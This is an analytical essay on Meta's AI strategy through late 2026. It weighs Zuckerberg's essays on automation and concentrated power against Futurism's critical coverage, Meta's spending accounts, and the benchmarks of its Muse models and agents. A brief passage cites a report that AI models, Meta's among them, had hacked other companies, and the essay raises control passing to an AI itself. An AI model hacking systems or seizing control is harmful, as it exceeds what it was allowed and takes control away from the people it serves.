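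The main disagreement is over whether employers gain by automating. Zuckerberg argues that computing power will always be limited, so it would be wasteful to use it for existing jobs if people can use it to invent very valuable things. Demand from inventors could make computing too expensive to use for those jobs. For example, if a task costs $40 in wages or $10 in computing, the employer will automate it unless inventors bid up the price of computing more than fourfold.

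However, Zuckerberg also writes that self-improving AI might get 100 times as much intelligence from the same electricity. The task would then need 10 cents of computing, and the price of computing would have to rise more than 400-fold to protect the job. Inventors would also get more for their money and might bid higher, so the outcome is uncertain. But Zuckerberg gives no reason to think that prices would settle high enough to protect most workers.

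Zuckerberg has a better reply about employment as a whole. Companies may shrink, he writes, but there could be more of them, and he predicts "more employment over time rather than less". Adler's argument does not rule this out, because people who lose one job to a machine may find another. Futurism went further and raised the possibility of mass unemployment, which assumes that new jobs will not appear fast enough. Zuckerberg assumes they will, and mentions "recent statistics" in his favour without saying which ones.

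Adler's claim that a restrictive company would lose to its rivals is plausible but stronger than his argument needs. Meta could perhaps forbid automation and still do well with consumers, and employers would buy their AI elsewhere. But if a law bound every AI company, no permissive rival could legally sell to employers. Open-weight models make a ban by one company even less useful, since Meta cannot monitor what people do with a model on their own machines.

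Adler is right that good intentions at Meta would not stop automation, but they might affect how fast it comes. In 2026, Zuckerberg claimed that the transition will be much harder if the labs focused on automating office work take the lead, and easier if AI improves people's own abilities first. That claim is more modest than the contrast he drew in 2025, and easier to defend.

### Concentrated power as the main danger

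The 2026 essay focuses more on who will control superintelligence than on jobs. Zuckerberg thinks the greatest danger is that control will go to a few people, companies or governments, or to an AI itself. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, he argues, that person could win in court even when in the wrong, but if everyone had one, trials would be fairer than they are now. He applies the same reasoning to hacking and business, and concludes that "there is no such thing as a singular benevolent superintelligence."

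The lawyer example works because each lawyer can answer the other, but with biological weapons, a brilliant biologist on one side does not cancel out a brilliant poisoner on the other. Zuckerberg, who partly recognizes this, calls for "additional humility" about biological risk and tighter control of physical materials. He also says that society's defenders must always have more power than its attackers. That requires some concentration of power, mostly in governments.

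Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon* compared superintelligence to the dragons in the television series *House of the Dragon*, where a ruling family splits and both sides keep their dragons. (The column discloses that its writer's fiancé works at Anthropic, a Meta rival.) Chan and Ortutay (2026) collected other reactions in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, noted that AI models, including Meta's own, had recently hacked other companies, and asked why Meta thought anyone could control something far smarter. Matt Lane of the digital-rights group Fight for the Future agreed with Zuckerberg about open source but said that only Meta would benefit if everyone used Meta's systems.

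Zuckerberg controls Meta, so his argument also applies to him. He acknowledges this in the essay and says he should not be the sole decision-maker. Meta's board is to approve the safety criteria for new models and check each release against them. This does limit him, though a founder who controls a company usually has a large say in choosing its board.

### Open and closed models now

In the 2025 letter, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". A year later he said Meta would "resume releasing some open source models soon", which implies that it had stopped. On the day of the essay, Meta announced Muse Glimmer, an open-weight model small enough to run on a personal computer. Its standard licence avoids the old dispute over Llama's licence conditions. Meta also said it would give developers access to a more powerful model, Muse Spark 1.2.

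The more capable models that followed on 12 October 2026 are proprietary, according to Chen (2026) in *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI*. Developers pay by use for Muse Wonder, and Muse Wonder Full requires a subscription. Meta therefore now gives away some smaller models and keeps control of its best ones, whereas in the Llama 3 generation it gave away even a model with 405 billion parameters.

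This fits poorly with the essay, in which Zuckerberg wrote that the most dangerous course would be for leading labs to train powerful models and keep them "for themselves". Meta is not quite doing that, since it sells access to Muse Wonder. But it can change the price or withdraw the service at any time, which it could not do to someone who had already downloaded Llama.

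## Whether the spending has produced results

Meta has spent far more on AI since the summer of 2025 than it has earned from selling it. Tangermann was right that the spending would drain the company's cash. His criticism of Meta's models was harsh in July 2026 and is now out of date. There is less evidence on agents than either Tangermann or Zuckerberg suggests.

### Five articles in ten months

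After Meta reported results in October 2025, Tangermann wrote that "out of control AI spending" was starting to rattle investors. Meta had forecast spending of $70 billion to $72 billion for the year, and Brian Mulberry, a portfolio manager quoted in The Wall Street Journal, wanted the company to show when it would recoup the money. Meta's shares fell more than 11% in a day, even though revenue beat estimates. Tangermann included Zuckerberg's reply that Meta was "seeing the returns in the core business" and did not want to underinvest.

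Meta's previous forecast had been $66 billion to $72 billion, so it had raised only the bottom of the range. That is a small change to explain an 11% fall. Investors were probably worried about later years, and the quarter also included a tax bill that Tangermann does not mention. The bill was almost $19 billion, or 87% of pre-tax profit, according to the comparison figures from Meta (2026).

On 7 July 2026, Tangermann contrasted Meta's $145 billion of AI spending with Zuckerberg's disappointment, reported by Reuters, at the pace of agent development. Zuckerberg told staff to expect larger benefits within three to six months, which would be by the start of January 2027.

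Three weeks later Tangermann asked whether Zuckerberg was trying to destroy Meta. Yahoo Finance had called the shares "dead money for more than a year", and Tangermann warned that another increase in spending could push them lower. Within days Meta raised the bottom of its 2026 spending range from $125 billion to $130 billion. In *Mark Zuckerberg’s Pivot to AI Is Blowing Up in His Face Spectacularly*, Tangermann (2026) reported on 31 July that the shares had lost over 11% in five days, although that period began before the announcement. When Meta released its results, Zuckerberg defended the extra spending, saying it was "accelerating every part of our core business".

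In *Mark Zuckerberg Had a Secret Plan to Replace Meta Staff*, published on 28 August, Tangermann (2026) summarized a Reuters investigation of Meta's plan to replace thousands of its staff with AI agents. The plan was codenamed Project Organization Transformation (Project OT). Meta laid off almost 8,000 people in May but called off a second round of layoffs.

Zuckerberg had already conceded part of this in June, when he admitted mistakes in the reorganisation in an internal memo, according to 张's article *Meta从“催着用AI”变“管着用AI”，扎克伯格承认犯错* on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. He also said he expected no more company-wide layoffs in 2026, which suggests that he had dropped or at least postponed the second wave two months before Reuters described the plan.

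### Three claims that need different evidence

In his 28 July article, Tangermann moves within a few sentences from burning cash, to OpenAI and Anthropic "destroying" Meta, to employees who prefer competitors' models. His coverage as a whole makes three claims, each of which could be true without the others, though this passage makes them sound like one failure.

- Meta spends too much. The evidence would be returns that fall short of the cost of the data centres over their working lives. Low cash flow is not enough, because any large investment costs money before it earns any.
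- Meta's models are behind. Independent tests of competing models at the same date would show this, along with what developers choose to use when price is not the reason.
- AI agents do not work as promised. Here one would want to know how often agents finish real tasks without someone repairing the result, and whether smaller teams using them produce as much as before.

When Zuckerberg and his executives planned the Project OT reorganisation, they were optimistic about tools like Anthropic's Claude Code. The plan's failure is therefore evidence of the limits of the best agents in early 2026, but little evidence about the quality of Meta's own models. Meta could also build the best model in the world and still lose money on it.

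### Spending and the accounts

Meta's capital expenditure will roughly double this year. In October, the company again raised the bottom of its forecast range, to $135 billion, and left the top at $145 billion. The quarterly figures below are in billions of dollars.

| | Third quarter 2025 | Second quarter 2026 | Third quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 51.2 | 60.8 | 64.6 |
| Net income | 2.7 | 15.9 | 9.9 |
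| Capital expenditure | 19.4 | 31.0 | 34.9 |
| Free cash flow | 10.6 | 0.8 | −2.1 |

Tangermann had good material in Meta's second-quarter results. Carey (2026) reported in *Meta Q2 Results* that revenue rose 28% from a year earlier but net income fell 14%. Free cash flow fell 91%, to $784 million. In *Zuckerberg’s AI vision collides with Meta’s $135bn spending reality*, Randall (2026) thought this drop raised hard questions about the near-term case for investing in Meta.

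The third quarter was worse for cash, and its profit is harder to interpret. Operating income fell 37%, mainly because Meta took a charge of about $10 billion for its settlement with the states over young users. Without that charge, operating income would have been $22.9 billion, according to Gerut (2026) in *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*. That is about 12% more than a year earlier. (Gerut dates the earlier figure to the second quarter of 2025, but Meta's table has it in the third.) The settlement was not the only pressure on profit, because even without the charge, costs grew by about 36% while revenue grew by 26%.

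The settlement probably explains little of the negative cash flow, since Meta will pay the states over a decade. Before paying for new buildings and chips, Meta brought in roughly $32.8 billion in the quarter (free cash flow plus capital expenditure), up from $30 billion a year earlier. Capital expenditure grew by $15.5 billion over the same period.

Tangermann's use of the phrase "cash bonfire" in October 2025 was premature, since Meta still had $10.6 billion left over that quarter. By the third quarter of 2026, the spending exceeded what the business generated. Gerut reports that Meta is now moving investment out of its virtual-reality division and creating a new class of stock to help fund AI.

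Whether Meta is spending too much depends on the returns. Advertising brought in $63.06 billion of the quarter's revenue, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (2026). All Meta's other revenue, including anything it earned from selling AI, came to about $1.5 billion, so if the investment is paying off, it must be mostly through advertising. Meta showed 10% more ads and charged 14% more for each, and better AI could help with both by keeping people on the apps longer and matching ads to them more accurately.

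But the figures don't show how much of that growth Meta would have had with half the data centres. They also don't separate the systems that rank posts and ads from the much-publicised language models. Zuckerberg's statement that "our investments are paying off" is plausible for the ranking systems but mostly a forecast for the language models. Mike Proulx, a Forrester analyst quoted in Tangermann's article of 31 July, made the criticism more carefully than Tangermann did, saying Meta was "spending ahead of proven product demand".

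Zuckerberg more or less agrees that the spending was a gamble. In a podcast released with Muse Wonder, he recalled being ready to spend $100 billion or $200 billion with no idea whether the plan would work. Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, kept telling him that failure would be very bad, according to 刘 (2026), in *花数百亿美元赌AI，扎克伯格终于等到Meta的翻身仗？*, from the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The headline of Dina (2026), *Zuckerberg admits Meta spent $200B on AI without knowing it would work*, presents the higher figure as money already spent.

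The sums are so large because computing clusters are expensive. According to the podcast, a cluster that draws one gigawatt of power costs $50 billion to $60 billion to build and about $15 billion a year to run. Meta's whole capital budget for 2026 would pay for between two and three of them.

Melissa Otto of S&P Global expects technology companies to spend $790 billion on infrastructure in 2026, up from $404 billion in 2025, so Meta's doubling of its own spending is in line with the industry. This weakens the picture of Meta's founder as unusually reckless, though the whole industry may be overspending, as Tangermann suspects.

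The share price is the least useful evidence here, though Tangermann relies on it most. It reflects investors' expectations, which changed quickly. On 28 July Tangermann wrote that capital expenditure was "erasing any appetite for Meta on Wall Street". In September the shares rose by nearly 30%, which 刘 links to the reception of the Muse agent. They rose about another 5% in after-hours trading on the October results, despite the negative cash flow.

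The 31 July article also says that user numbers and engagement "continue to slide", and links to a story on the first quarter. MediaPost's *Meta Q3* (2026) reports that Meta was adding users in the third quarter.

### The Muse models

The 31 July article carries Tangermann's byline, bringing his confirmed articles on Meta's AI to seven. His main claim about the technology is that Meta had been "practically absent from the frontier AI model race" despite committing well over $100 billion. He cites The Wall Street Journal on delays in giving developers access to Muse Spark, and Axios on its weakness against models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

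When Meta launched the first Muse Spark in April, an executive said that it did not mark a new state of the art, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark, first AI model under Alexandr Wang* (2026). Meta's AI lab had spent the previous nine months rebuilding its technology from scratch, according to Fortune (2026).

Version 1.1 was a clear improvement. It came out on 9 July, when *Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark* (Weiss, 2026) reported it, not on 11 July as Tangermann writes. The newsletter article *Meta Sparks A Price War* rated it strong at using tools, "roughly second-tier" overall and cheap. On 17 July the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) counted Meta among four companies that had come within single digits of the top score on its Intelligence Index, which combines several tests. On the firm's coding index, Muse Spark 1.1 scored 69, compared with 80 for the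 leader, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Muse Spark cost 26 cents a task, about a tenth as much as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

Some well-informed people shared Tangermann's view of the race. Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues (2026), of the research firm SemiAnalysis, wrote on 9 July that the frontier had increasingly felt like a contest between OpenAI and Anthropic alone. Still, "practically absent" describes Meta better in the year between Llama 4 and Muse Spark than at the end of July, when it was behind but competing, and doing rather well on price.

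The claim was soon out of date. On 2 September Meta released Muse Spark 1.3, which Wang called "very competitive with frontier models" in Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026). Wang had an interest in praising the model, but Artificial Analysis ranked its strongest version third, behind two Claude models, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 62 on Intelligence Index, Sits Third Overall* (2026). Only Meta's partners could use that version. On 12 October, Muse Wonder scored 52 and Muse Wonder Full 56, compared with 58 for Claude Opus 5.5, which led, and 53 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

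Meta's position looked much worse a month later, in November, when Artificial Analysis scored Muse Wonder at 44 and Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5.2 at 65. Muse Wonder had not deteriorated, but the firm revises its index from time to time, and scores from different versions are not comparable. For example, Claude Fable 5.1 ranked above a model with 62 points in September but had only 53 in October, according to Wallstreetcn. The November scores probably come from an even newer version, and the 44 is for the standard Muse Wonder, not the stronger Full model. The 21-point gap is still real, and part of it presumably reflects progress at Anthropic.

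Early users also had doubts about Muse Wonder. 刘 describes an engineer who spent $200 on it and found it far below the leading labs' models, and another user who paid $14.30 for a rocket scene that looked worse than one that the Chinese model Kimi made for $6.95. Two complaints are weak evidence, but after Llama 4 people have reason to check Meta's scores against ordinary use. Muse Wonder's price advantage has also shrunk. It costs $4.52 a task, nearly three times as much as its predecessor and more than GPT-6 Astra.

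As of December 2026, Meta is competing in AI but is some distance behind the leader. It is still defensible to call the company "behind", but no longer to call it "practically absent", as Tangermann did.

### Agents at Meta and in people's phones

Tangermann's July and August articles are about agents that do employees' work. Project OT is good evidence that Meta expected too much of them. Meta had every reason to make the plan succeed and had access to the best tools, yet it gave up on the second round of cuts. The agents may still have saved a lot of time, even if they couldn't take over whole jobs.

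Meta's employees used AI heavily. An internal leaderboard called "Claudeonomics" reportedly recorded 73.7 trillion tokens over 30 days and awarded titles such as "Token Legend" to the heaviest users. Some staff ran agents on several tasks at once just to raise their totals. Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, warned that token use did not measure impact, and Meta closed the leaderboard. In June it told staff that internal AI use would cost billions of dollars this year and that it wanted them to move from Claude to its own coding tool. The usage figures therefore don't show that the agents were worth their cost, and for some employees they may suggest the opposite.

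The technology has improved since Zuckerberg's remark in July. In results that Meta published with Muse Wonder Full, the model scored 57.5% on SWE-Marathon, a test of very long software tasks, compared with 46.3% for Claude Opus 5.5. On OSWorld, a test of computer use, it scored 78.4, compared with 81.8 for Opus. These results are strong, but they come from the company selling the model, and a score of 57.5% on SWE-Marathon means that human engineers would still have a good deal of work to do.

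On 8 September, Meta launched a separate product, the Muse agent, as an assistant that looks like a text-message thread, acts without being prompted and keeps working on long tasks. It runs on its own virtual machine, a simulated computer in Meta's cloud, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Zuckerberg said in October that more than 10 million people had set it up.

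That is a lot of people for a product about six weeks old, and it partly answers Proulx's point about unproven demand. But people can set up an agent in an evening just out of curiosity. The total does not measure how many people still use Muse, how many pay for it or how often it completes what they ask.

The complaints in Futurism are no better as a measure of results. *It Turns Out That Meta's Muse AI Has an Amazingly Dirty Secret* (Landymore, 2026) disputes Meta's claim that the agent can phone businesses for its user, which is at least a direct test of a promise. *Man's Meta Muse Agent Sends Him Message So Bizarre* (Landymore, 2026) is about one software engineer who gave up on Muse after an unexpected message.

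In his only confirmed article on the Muse agent, from 4 November, Tangermann reports Alex Stamos's warning against giving the agent sensitive logins. This security concern would apply even if the agent did everything Meta promised. A more capable agent might increase the risk, since people would trust it with more of their accounts.
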